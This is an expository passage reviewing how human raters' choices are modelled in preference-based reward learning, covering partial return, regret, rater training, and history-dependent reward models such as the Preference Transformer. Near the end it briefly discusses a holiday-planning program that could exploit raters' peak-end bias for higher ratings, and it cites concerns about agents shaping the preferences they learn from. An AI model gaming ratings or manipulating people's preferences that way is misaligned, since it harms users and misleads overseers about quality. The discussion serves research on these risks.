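Suppose a rater assigns a value of 5 to the time saved by passing a slow car and $-100$ to a crash. If she thinks the car will crash in 1 percent of its attempts to pass, she values an attempt at $0.99 \times 5 - 0.01 \times 100 = 3.95$. If she holds the same values but thinks it will crash in 10 percent of attempts, an attempt is worth $4.5 - 10 = -5.5$ to her, and she should prefer a car that stays behind.

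In the experiment, one group first watched a video of the car obeying the rules and safely overtaking a slower car. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. Both clips in a pair showed the car driving on the same path for the same length of time. In one, the car drove faster, which could end badly if it executed the driving imperfectly. In the other, it drove slower and had more room for error.

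If the two groups want the same things from a car, neither partial return nor regret predicts a difference between them, because everyone's clips contained the same events and optimal driving does not depend on how well this car drives. But people who had seen the crash chose the safer clips more often than people who had seen the good driving ($p = 0.015$). Dandekar and colleagues call the effect small. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crash will have the stronger average preference for safe driving about 65 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

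The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the experiment does not establish which video had the effect. The result also depends on several choices in the analysis. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly removed 8 so that each group had 46 people. They then used only answers given with extreme confidence and averaged them for each person. They argue that less confident answers on such websites often come from people who are rushing. But beliefs about the car might matter most for people who are unsure of their answers.

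Another explanation is that the crash made people care more about safety in general. To check whether it had changed their opinion of this car, Dandekar and colleagues asked which skills the car still needed to learn. The language model GPT-4 rated the safety expressed in each answer from 1 to 10, and the ratings were lower after the crash video. This suggests that the video changed beliefs about the car, but people may also have become more concerned about safety, and that concern may have driven their choices.

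The instructions may have strengthened the effect. The researchers told people that their answers would improve a self-driving car, to make them think more about how a learning car might behave in similar situations and less about the clips themselves. Raters asked only to grade two clips might rely less on such beliefs.

If the effect is real, it counts against both partial return and regret as complete descriptions of human choices, without favoring either. It fits bootstrapped return with the rater's own estimates, since a person who has seen the car crash should expect less from what follows. It also fits the assumption of Assmus and colleagues that raters anticipate the future of the agent they are watching, although Dandekar and colleagues mean the agent as it will be after training. These possibilities were harder to notice in the delivery game because Knox and colleagues computed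 all state values for an optimal driver.

### Reasons that raters give

Researchers can also ask people why they chose a clip. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected reasons for 350 comparisons of a simulated robot driving off-road. For each pair, a person selected the better path and marked one or more reasons from a list that included "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness".

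Their method uses these marks as additional training data. A neural network assigns a reward to each step, and the discounted sum of these rewards predicts which path the person chose. The same network also predicts the reasons from its internal description of the steps, averaged over the path. Training minimizes the sum of both errors, with the error on the reasons weighted one fifth as much, plus a small penalty for rewards that are large or change abruptly. Training on the reasons thus pushes the network to use features that people mention, such as the distance to obstacles.

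The robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5 percent of test runs when the learned reward was added to its ordinary task reward, and in 67.5 percent with the task reward alone. This difference measures the benefit of adding human feedback. It is not evidence that these people judged by summed reward, because both the learned reward and the choice rule behind it are based on that assumption.

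Most of the reasons people gave fit both partial return and regret. Both paths in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles, and for complete paths of this kind the two models differ only through chance. "Shorter path" could mean that the person counted a penalty for each step or saw a detour as a mistake. "Smoothness" is harder for either model to explain, because whether a turn is abrupt can depend on what the robot did just before, which a reward for a single step may not capture.

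A more informative list would use pairs on which the competing statistics disagree and offer reasons that correspond to each statistic. For segments X and Z in the corridor, a rater could say that X ended closer to the goal, that Z made as much progress from a worse position, or that both agents acted correctly. Researchers would still need to compare the reasons with the choices, because the outcome bias in the experiment by Aiyer and colleagues showed that people do not always judge by the standard they profess.

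## Changing the question or the training so that people fit the model

The delivery-game and driving experiments test which formula best describes how people already choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead pick a preference model and try to get raters to choose the way it describes. The rater's reward function, which represents what she wants from the agent, should stay the same, and only the way she turns it into a choice should change.

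In the corridor example, a reward of −1 per step can lead to two different answers, depending on the question. If asked which of X and Y she prefers, a rater will probably choose X, where the agent approaches the goal. If asked which clip has the higher total reward, she should say that they are equal. A program can learn from either answer if it is told which question she was answering.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give two reasons for influencing how raters choose instead of improving the formula that models their choices. First, people differ, and much of what affects their choices is hard to model, so even a better formula won't match them exactly. Second, a formula that described human choices perfectly could still be a poor one to learn with, because it might need too much computation or too many comparisons. A designer may want people to use partial return because it is easy to compute,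 or regret because it is identifiable, regardless of how they choose without intervention.

### Two outcomes

In January 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reported three experiments that used the delivery game from the 2022 study. They taught everyone the game's rewards, randomly assigned people to groups, and compared each treated group with a control group. Their April 2026 revision added two follow-ups.

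Each experiment has two outcomes. One is whether people's choices moved toward the target model, which the researchers wanted them to follow. The researchers measured this by the model's cross-entropy loss on the choices, given the true rewards, and by how many choices a noiseless version of the model would predict correctly. The noiseless version always picks the segment with the better statistic.

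The researchers also tested whether the learned reward improved. As in the 2022 study, the program learned from many random subsets of the choices, here using the target model, and the researchers counted how often the resulting policy was near-optimal.

| What changed | Target model | People (treated / control) | Choices predicted (control → treated) | Change in loss | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
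| Statistic shown on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | *p* < 0.01 | Better |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | *p* < 0.01 | Better |
| Raters taught the statistic | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | *p* < 0.01 | Worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | *p* < 0.01 | Better |
| Taught in one game, tested in another | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | *p* < 0.01 | Better |
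| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Not significant | Better |
| Only the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | *p* < 0.05 | Better |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | *p* = 0.685 | Better |
| Only the question, in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | *p* = 0.876 | Better |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | *p* = 0.412 | Mixed |

Raters could also answer "same", so random answers would not necessarily score 50 percent. The last column is the researchers' own reading of their learning curves, which they did not test for significance.

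The *p*-values also need some caution because the tests treat every choice as independent, although each person in the four smaller experiments made about 50 choices. If answers from the same person had a correlation of only 0.05, 500 answers from ten people would carry about as much information as 145 independent ones. The large shifts toward partial return would probably still be significant under a stricter test, but the smaller ones might not.

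### Showing the numbers on screen

In the first experiment, one group saw each van's score (its partial return) next to the clip. Another group saw the best score possible from the start, the best score still possible after the van's moves, and the difference between them, which is the regret but was labeled "opportunity cost". The control group saw only the clips. The researchers asked all three groups "Which shows better behavior?" and did not tell anyone to use the numbers.

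People used the figures on the screen anyway. Everyone had already seen all the figures while practicing the game, so the effect came from having one set in view when they chose. Still, about a quarter of the choices did not follow the statistic shown.

This was only a proof of concept, because to display a score, the designer must already know the reward function that the method is supposed to learn.

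Near-optimal policies also became more common with either target. For partial return, this held at every dataset size except the largest, where the treated and control groups did equally well. But the groups compared different mixes of pairs. A second round of data collection, with 25 raters for partial return, 22 for regret and 8 for the control group, added pairs in which one van finished early. Such pairs made up 46 percent of the partial return data but only 21 percent of the control data. Reward learning with the partial return model needs them to determine whether an extra step is good or bad, so some of the improvement may have come from the pairs rather than the raters.

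### Teaching raters to calculate

A designer can teach people to calculate a statistic without knowing the reward function of the target task. In the second experiment, one group learned to calculate partial return and another learned to calculate regret. These two groups and a third then compared the same 500 pairs of segments, with each person judging 50 pairs. Both segments in a pair started on the same square.

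The partial return group learned to compute the "score so far" and practiced on three segments, then compared six pairs without guidance. Next, the researchers told them to choose the path with the higher score so far and gave them feedback on six more pairs. The researchers then warned them against choosing a van because it looked likely to score more later, and gave them six final pairs to practice on.

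The regret group went through similar steps with the "biggest possible final score", which is the van's score so far plus the most it could still earn. This is the bootstrapped return with optimal values. It ranks two segments exactly as regret does when they start on the same square and nothing is random.

Trained raters also answered a different question from the control group. They had to say which path scored higher by the method they had learned, while the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the training and a very direct question.

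Choices moved toward both targets, but the shift toward regret was smaller because the control group already followed regret fairly closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that training did not simply help people understand the game's rewards, because a group with a better understanding should fit both models better, and the group trained on partial return fitted regret worse than the control group did. This is a good argument for partial return, but the exclusions leave some doubt about regret. The researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group for poor comprehension or attention, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Practice at working out the best possible score may also have taught people how the game works.

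Rewards learned from raters trained on regret led to near-optimal policies more often than rewards learned from the control group. Rewards learned from raters trained on partial return did so less often than the control group's, even though these raters followed the partial return model much more closely.

The likely cause is the constant that partial return leaves undetermined. Only 72 of the 500 pairs contained a segment that ended early, because the researchers generated segments from random moves and didn't select the types of pair that partial return needs. To test this, they added 50 pairs in which one van reached the destination early and the other kept driving, and had a program label them by partial return. The partial return model then did better on every group's data at every dataset size, while the regret model's results hardly changed. The program used the true rewards, so the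 test shows which information was missing but not that people would have supplied it.

Training raters to follow a model can't add information the model can't use. If partial return cannot distinguish a penalty per step from a bonus per step on a given set of pairs, neither can a rater who judges by partial return. The partial return model even learned good rewards from people trained to judge by regret, possibly because it recovers something close to the optimal advantage from their answers.

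### Carrying the lesson to another game

The first follow-up comes closer to how a designer would use such training. People learned partial return or regret in the delivery game and then moved to a game about a spaceship trying to reach Earth. The player loses 5 points for an ordinary step, 15 for a step through an asteroid field, and 100 for the worst ending. The researchers taught people the new rewards but did not retrain them in the statistic.

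Partial return training carried over, but regret training did not. The first result is clear in the loss, but the paper gives conflicting p-values for the gain in accuracy, *p* = 0.049 in an appendix and *p* < 0.01 in the summary.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 and the partial return group at 1.2. The regret group also rated their own skill at finding the statistic at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for the partial return group. Both differences were significant. But a rating of 2.4 is near the easy end, so a lack of skill may explain the failure better than fatigue does.

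There was also less room for improvement, since regret already predicted 73 percent of the control group's choices. Partial return predicted 86 percent of the trained raters' choices, which suggests that they followed it more closely than the untrained raters followed regret, although the researchers say the opposite.

Regret training improved the learned rewards in the new game, although it had not measurably changed how well people's choices fitted the model. The paper doesn't explain this. Trained raters may have made fewer mistakes about the few facts that matter most for a good route, or the improvement may be luck. The learning curves come from repeatedly splitting the same ten people's answers, which does not rule out that those ten were unusual.

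### Changing only the question

Even a short course takes time, and some statistics are hard to teach. The cheapest intervention leaves the training alone and rewords the question:

| Target model | Question |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | "Which path do you prefer?" |
| Partial return | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" |
| Regret | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" |
| Change in expected return (only in the game with chance) | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" |

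The researchers voted among themselves on the wordings for partial return and regret. One losing proposal for partial return was "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?", which seems closer to the formula than the winning one.

Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices toward partial return by about 10 percentage points, roughly half as much as teaching did. Asking about decision-making had no clear effect. The regret model's loss fell slightly, but so did its accuracy. The paper's summary nevertheless lists both as trends in the intended direction. Under all three questions, people's choices still depended on where the van ended up. Christiano and colleagues told raters to consider only what they saw in the clip, and this result suggests that their instructions may have reduced the influence of such end states without eliminating it.

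Both reworded questions led to near-optimal policies more often than the neutral question did. With the regret question, learning again improved without a clear shift in people's choices.

These experiments could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers chose 500 comparisons because datasets of that size were enough to detect the influence of numbers on the screen, a much stronger effect. They also limited every group to nine raters, because only nine of the 22 people in the group asked about decision-making had passed the checks when recruiting ended.

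### Decisions and outcomes in a game with chance

The last experiment added tunnels with random exits to the delivery game, so that regret and change in expected return could disagree. Passing through a tunnel carries no extra penalty, and is a good decision far from the destination but a bad one close to it.

Suppose the tunnel's possible exits are worth 20, 30 and 40 to an optimal driver, so entering it is worth 30, and that entering is the best move available. One van enters and comes out at the worst exit. Another drives two squares away from the tunnel and will have to come back, which wastes 4 points. The first van has a regret of 0, but its expected return has fallen by 10. For the second, both the regret and the fall are 4. A rater who judges by regret chooses the first van with probability 0.98, while one who judges by the change in expected return almost always chooses the second.

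Asking people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" should direct their attention to where the van ends up as well as what it has earned, but it did not significantly move their choices toward the change in expected return. It did make their choices fit regret significantly better than the control group's did (*p* < 0.05 in the main text, *p* < 0.01 in an appendix). The researchers had not predicted this and call it an unintended effect.

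The question may have made people more consistent without getting them to grade decisions. That would explain why their answers had a lower loss than the control group's under both models. When the researchers asked directly about decision-making, the regret model's accuracy fell.

The question about where to start improved the rewards learned with its target model. The question about decision-making led to better policies with larger datasets, but equal or worse ones with smaller datasets.

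### What untrained raters follow

The control groups may be the most useful part of these experiments, since few other researchers have collected human choices with known rewards. In all four control groups without chance, regret predicted more choices than partial return did, by 7 percentage points in the first experiment and by 13 to 15 in the other three.

This happened even though practice may have nudged people toward partial return. In the later experiments, the control groups saw the "score so far" while learning the delivery game, and nobody taught them to estimate what a van could still earn.

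Regret also predicted 56 percent of choices in the first control group, compared with 69 to 73 percent in the later ones. In the first experiment the two segments started in different places, so a rater who judges by regret has to allow for a difficult start. The 2022 study found that people make only about half of that allowance, which would produce such a gap. But the first experiment also differed in its question, recruitment website and pairs, many of which the researchers had picked because the models predict different choices for them.

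The later control groups, which involved no chance, show that untrained raters care about where the van ends up. But both segments started on the same square, so these results cannot show whether people use regret, change in expected return or bootstrapped return.

Only the game with tunnels could separate regret from change in expected return, and the two predicted choices almost equally well. Change in expected return predicted 67.8 percent of the control group's choices and regret 65.9 percent. That is a difference of nine or ten choices out of 500, all made by the same ten people. The two statistics also differ only for segments in which a van enters a tunnel, so many of the comparisons may not have helped to separate them. A sharper test would show two vans that take the same tunnel from the same square and come out at different exits. A rater who judges by regret would have no preference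 as long as both then drive well. The outcome bias in the medical experiment by Aiyer and colleagues suggests that many people would still prefer one van to the other.

### Whether a trained answer is still a preference

One can object that this kind of training changes what it is supposed to help measure. The people who learned partial return were told which path counts as better, received feedback on their practice answers, and then had to say which path had the highest score so far, which is closer to arithmetic than to stating a preference. Many of them also weren't fully convinced by the rule. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), they rated it 4.2 on average, while the regret group rated theirs 6.3. In the experiment with the second game, the ratings were 4.8 and 6.6.

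Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't try to change the reward function, only how people use it to choose between clips. On this view, a choice is evidence about the rater's reward function and doesn't have to express her overall opinion of the two clips. It doesn't matter that she half disagrees with the rule, as long as she applies it to her own rewards and the program interprets her choices using the same rule.

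The reply holds in these experiments almost by design, because the researchers assigned the rewards, tested whether people had understood them, and could check afterwards whether the program recovered them. But a person who rates a household robot has her own wishes, and nobody can check whether the training changed them. If she learned to judge by adding up points in a delivery game, she may start to overlook things that are hard to count, such as how gently the robot handles a cat.

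Teaching people the rule in a different game offers some protection, because the designer can correct how they use it there without telling them what to want from the robot. But regret, the statistic that people found most convincing, did not carry over from the other game.

The forum post *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* raises a related concern about agents that influence human preferences while learning from them. In the work of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the influence comes from the designers, who can at least disclose what they told the raters.

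A deeper problem is that the reply assumes a rater has a reward function to consult. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have no settled opinion and make up an answer on the spot from whatever cues they have. The paper places answers on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", which contain no information about what a person wants, to genuine preferences. In two human feedback datasets, the researchers found that inconsistency systematically pushed ratings in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6 percent of prompts.

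If they are right, training raters could hide the problem. A rater with no opinion about two clips can still learn a rule and apply it consistently. Her answers would fit the target model well, and the low loss would look like success. The delivery game cannot show whether this happens, because the researchers gave everyone a reward function before the comparisons began.

### Preference labels as survey answers

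The objection also assumes that raters' preferences are untouched until training disturbs them, but ordinary raters get instructions too. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) point out that companies tell raters in advance how to interpret good behavior, then filter out or merge their disagreements. They compare the process to survey research, because it elicits, filters and combines human judgments, and to content moderation, because it determines what a system may say. Booth also worked on the delivery-game experiments.

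They find that current practices fall short of established standards for surveys. One shortcoming concerns construct validity, which is whether a question measures what the researcher thinks it measures. Choosing a preference model involves an assumption about what the question measures. A researcher who fits a partial return model to people's answers assumes that the question measured partial return, but "Which path do you prefer?" apparently does not.

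Raters' beliefs about the purpose of their answers can matter as much as the wording. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. In five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU, the researchers' university, these participants were more likely to hold out for a fair share even when it cost them money, whether or not they could benefit from the trained AI themselves.

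People may have changed their behavior because they wanted to teach the AI fairness, or simply because they disliked unfair offers. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers tested a version where people could earn more, both immediately and later, by accepting unfair offers. People still rejected these offers, which suggests they relied more on intuition than calculation. Kool cautions in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the 2024 study did not ask people about their motives.

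Raters give up no money when they compare two clips, so the effect may not be the same size as it was when people rejected money. But the result means that telling raters what their answers are for can change those answers. Dandekar and colleagues deliberately told people that their answers would improve a self-driving car. A program that treats each choice as a judgment of the clip would misinterpret the choices of a rater who is trying to teach the car.

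In the 2024 study, participants who had trained an AI also kept rejecting unfair offers when they played again and learned that their choices would no longer train one. Raters who have learned a rule for one project may likewise apply it in the next. In the spaceship game, the designers wanted partial return training to carry over, but it would cause errors for another team that hired the same people and assumed that they judge by regret.

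## Judgments that depend on the whole sequence

Partial return, regret and bootstrapped return measure different things, but each assigns a number to every step and adds the numbers up, with at most an extra term for the first or last state. A step's number doesn't depend on what came before it, so none of the three can describe a rater who cares about the order of events, judges one event in the light of another, or lets a single moment outweigh the rest of the clip. Regret does make some steps count more than others, since a blunder adds more regret than a small detour, but the same blunder in the same state adds the same amount whatever led up to it.

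Suppose a kitchen robot should wash its gripper before it touches food. In one clip it washes the gripper and then touches the food, and in another it does the same things in the reverse order. If the state records only the gripper's position, both clips have the same partial return under every reward function that gives the moves in between the same total reward. The model then gives each clip a 0.5 probability of being preferred, but few people would be indifferent.

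Researchers call a reward non-Markovian if it depends on earlier events. A designer can often make it Markovian by adding the relevant fact to the state, in this case whether the gripper is clean. But she has to know which facts matter to the rater. To capture the "smoothness" that people could cite in the off-road experiment by Nayak and colleagues, she would have to include the robot's recent steering in the state.

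### Peaks, endings and duration

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) studied how people judge a sequence of moments as a whole. In the short trial, participants held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose gradually to 15 °C. Most of them found the last 30 seconds still painful, but distinctly less so. When they later had to pick one trial to repeat, 69 percent chose the long one.

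Adding up the pain of each moment can't explain this choice, because the long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more. The result fits other evidence that duration has little effect on how people later judge a painful experience, which psychologists call duration neglect. According to the peak-end rule, the judgment depends mostly on the worst moment and the last one. Suppose the pain is 8 on a scale of 10 at 14 °C and falls evenly to 4 during the extra 30 seconds. The pain summed over every second is 480 for the short trial and 660 for the long one. The average of the worst and last moments is 8 for the short trial and 6 for the long one, so the long trial seems better.

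*Combining Experiences Over Time*, a study of remembered pain, points out that much psychological research assumes people judge an experience more favorably when they judge its parts more favorably. People's choices in the cold-water experiment are hard to reconcile with that assumption, because adding a painful part made the whole more attractive.

These participants judged from memory pain they had felt themselves for a minute or more. A rater watches someone else's behavior for a few seconds and feels nothing comparable. Duration neglect can't affect her choice if both clips are the same length, as they usually are. The worst moment and the ending might still matter to her, because one fall can spoil an otherwise good walk, but the experiment doesn't show that they do.

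Researchers could also easily mistake an effect of the ending for anticipation. The trial was over when participants took their hands out of the water, so the milder ending gave them no reason to expect anything better afterwards. A clip from the middle of a task is different, because the agent will continue from its last state. The players in the delivery game gave the van's final position almost as much weight as the reward inside the clip, presumably because they were thinking ahead. But with only three steps per clip, it is hard to rule out that they gave special weight to the last moment. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell raters that the task stops when the clip does. Raters who anticipate the future should then ignore the final position, while those who follow the peak-end rule should still give extra weight to the final reward.

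### A reward function with a memory

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, included the rater's memory in the formula. Their score for a trajectory of $T$ steps is

$$G(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t).$$

The hidden state $h$ summarizes what has happened so far, and the function $\delta$ updates it after each step. The hidden state can represent a fact about the environment that the person notices but the state omits, such as whether the gripper is clean, or something about the person, such as her mood. The mathematics is the same in both cases, as long as $h$ does not affect what happens in the environment.

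This sum can express any judgment of a whole sequence, because we can define the reward for each step as the change it makes to the running score. Under the peak-end rule, the running score in the cold-water example is −8 after 60 seconds. It then rises to −6 as the water warms up, so the extra 30 seconds get a total reward of +2 even though they are painful.

Early and colleagues learned such a function with multiple-instance learning, which trains a program on labels for groups of items to predict labels for the single items. Here each group is a trajectory labeled with its total score, and the items are its steps. Their programs use an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in order and keeps a running memory, which here holds only two numbers. One version predicts the total from the memory and treats the change in that prediction at each step as the reward. Another predicts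 a reward at every step and adds them up, so training corrects the rewards directly. The version that worked best on average also feeds the current step directly to the part that predicts the reward, which leaves the memory free for earlier events.

They tested these programs on five tasks in which the state omits something important:

| Task | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|
| Timer | A treasure zone costs 1 per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 per step after that |
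| Moving | The treasure zone moves from side to side |
| Key | The treasure pays only if the agent has already visited another zone to collect a key |
| Charger | The treasure pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone |
| Lunar lander | The craft must spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover |

In the key task, the mean squared error of the predicted totals was 7.8 without a memory and between 0.36 and 0.49 with one. The programs also tolerated bad labels fairly well. In the four simpler tasks, researchers had to swap at least 30 percent of the labels before the best version did as badly as the memoryless one with perfect labels, with one exception among the measures.

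Every label was a total score that a program calculated from a known reward function with a memory. The experiments therefore show that the method can find this kind of dependence when it exists, but not that human judgments contain it. They also don't show how well the method would work with comparisons, which contain much less information than numerical scores.

### What the policy has to remember

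A policy that depends only on the current state can fail even if the learned reward is perfect. Suppose the treasure gives a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it, and the agent had the key in half of its recorded visits. A learning algorithm that uses only the agent's position averages these rewards and assigns every visit a value of 0.5. The agent may then go straight to the treasure and get nothing. Knowing that the key matters doesn't solve the problem. Between the key and the treasure, the agent should move toward the key if it doesn't have it and toward the treasure if it does. A policy based on position alone can't distinguish these cases.

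The key task needs only one extra bit of memory, the timer task needs a count of the steps, and the charger task needs the charge level. An agent trained to please a rater who follows the peak-end rule would have to remember the worst moment so far.

Early and colleagues therefore also gave the agent the learned hidden state as input. Agents trained on the true rewards without any hidden state performed poorly. Agents trained with the best learned rewards and the learned hidden state came close to those given the true rewards and true hidden state, and outperformed them in the timer and lunar lander tasks. The researchers suggest that the learned hidden state was easier to use.

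If the memory represents a bias, designers also have to decide whether the agent should cater to it. Early and colleagues imagine a program that plans holidays and learns from customers' star ratings. If it learns the peak-end rule, it can get better ratings by spending the budget on one spectacular day and a pleasant last evening, even though this makes the rest of the trip worse. They leave open whether the program should do this, but argue that the reward model must include the bias either way. Unless the model represents the bias separately, the program would treat it as part of what people want.

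### Weights for important moments

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, combined history-dependent rewards with a weight for each step, partly because people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments. Their statistic for a clip of $H$ steps is

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t(\sigma)\, \hat r_t(s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t, a_t).$$

The reward for a step depends on everything up to that step, while its weight depends on the whole clip, including what happens later. The network that computes them is a transformer, which combines information from different positions in a sequence and calculates how much each position should contribute. These contributions are called attention weights. The computation has five steps:

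1. The network turns each state and each action into a vector, so a clip of 100 steps becomes 200 vectors.
2. A causal transformer, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, produces one summary vector for each step.
3. From each summary, another layer computes the reward $\hat r_t$ and two further vectors, a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$.
4. The layer compares every query with every key, including those of later steps, and averages the results into the importance weights:

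$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{H} e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}.$$

5. The weighted sum goes into the usual logistic rule, and the cross-entropy loss trains the rewards and weights together.

The weights sum to 1, so the statistic is an average rather than a total. If every step has the same reward, the clip gets the same score whatever its length, which resembles duration neglect. The weights also let one event largely determine the score. Suppose a robot takes three good steps, each with a reward of 1, and then falls, with a reward of −3. With equal weights the score is 0. If the fall has a weight of 0.7 and each good step 0.1, the score is −1.8.

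Kim and colleagues tested the method on a four-legged robot in a maze, on two robots that walk or hop, and on a robot arm that lifts a cube or moves a can. For each dataset, the researchers labeled 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips themselves. A program provided a second set of labels by always choosing the clip with the larger sum of task rewards. The table shows the resulting policies' average scores over four datasets per group. The robot-arm scores are success rates in percent. On the other scales, 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

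| Tasks | Labels from | Reward without memory | LSTM reward | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | People | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| | Program | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Walking and hopping | People | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| | Program | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm | People | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| | Program | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

With human labels, the Preference Transformer had the highest average in every group and came close to the results of training on the true task rewards (58.8, 84.4 and 78.6). With it, the hopping robot also learned to do a double backflip from 300 labels, while a reward without memory failed. The task needs memory because the reward depends on how many times the robot has already turned.

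However, the method uses the importance weights only to explain the labels, and trains the policy on $\hat r_t$ alone. In the example with the fall, the policy would receive 1, 1, 1 and −3, so the three good steps would again make up for the fall. Different rewards can also produce the same score. A two-step clip scores 3 if the rewards are 2 and 4 with equal weights, or if they are 0 and 4 with weights 0.25 and 0.75. The predicted preference is the same, but the policy is rewarded for the first step only in the first case.

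The policy also had no memory, although the reward depended on history. Kim and colleagues tried adding the previous step's predicted reward to the policy's input, but the average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in the maze and from 83.7 to 76.9 in walking and hopping. They suspect that the learning algorithm's settings suited only memoryless policies. A single number also holds very little information about a history of up to 100 steps, so the result doesn't show that memory is useless.

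### Importance from a world model

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, estimated the importance of each step using a world model trained without preference labels. The model is a transformer that predicts the next state from the states and actions so far. When it predicts what follows a clip, it places more attention weight on some steps than on others. Verma and Metcalf assume that people also attend to the steps with more weight, because people judging behavior concentrate on the moments that summarize it.

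Their method still assumes that raters judge by partial return, and the learned reward for a step still depends only on the current state and action. The attention weights $\alpha_t$ affect how the method divides a clip's total among its steps. It adds up the predicted rewards to get $\hat G$, gives each step the share $\alpha_t \hat G$ as a target, and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{preferences}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G\big)^2.$$

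Suppose the predicted rewards for three steps are 2, 2 and 2, and the attention weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The targets are then 0.6, 0.6 and 4.8. They still add up to 6, so changing the rewards to match them wouldn't change the predicted preference. The labels don't determine how the total is divided among the steps, and the penalty helps to settle this. But all the targets in a clip have the same sign as the total. If a clip contains a good moment worth 3 and a mistake worth −3, the total is 0 and the penalty pulls both rewards toward 0.

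In tests with labels from a program that compared sums of true rewards, the method had an average normalized success rate of 0.66 on robot-arm tasks, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE, the algorithm it extends. On simulated movement tasks, its normalized return was 0.59, compared with 0.48 for PEBBLE. On a window-opening task, the method did better with 20 percent wrong labels than PEBBLE did with none. Dividing the total equally among the steps worked about as well as PEBBLE, so the attention weights contributed to the improvement.

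Since the program weighted all steps equally, this improvement can't come from a match with human attention. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that what matters to the world model may not matter to a person. A dropped glass may hardly affect where a robot arm moves next, so a world model could give it little attention, even though it might be the only thing a rater notices.

### Whether the gains come from how people judge

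The human labels for the Preference Transformer are also weak evidence of how people weigh moments, because the researchers who gave them followed written rules. In the maze, they had to mark a clip down if the robot had fallen or was heading away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the robot in the other clip. For the hopping robot, an unsteady landing counted for more than the distance traveled. Under these rules, one event overrides others, which suits a model with importance weights.

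The program's labels allow a better test, because the program had no memory and favored no particular moment. In the maze, the Preference Transformer beat the memoryless reward by 24 points with these labels and by 29 with human ones. Most of its advantage there must therefore come from something other than the labeler's memory or emphasis on particular moments. Kim and colleagues suggest that a network with access to the history learns a better-shaped reward.

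For walking and hopping, the Preference Transformer led the memoryless reward by 21 points with human labels and by less than 1 with the program's. That looks more like evidence about people, but *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) got much better results from a memoryless reward trained on the same human labels, by tuning it carefully and also training it on shorter pieces of the clips. This reward averaged 87.8 for walking and hopping, compared with 62.4 for the memoryless reward in the original study and 83.7 for the Preference Transformer. For the robot arm, it averaged 79.7 and the Preference Transformer 74.7.

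Hejna and Sadigh's own method, Inverse Preference Learning, does without a separate reward network. It rearranges the definition of the action value to get the reward that a set of action values implies:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

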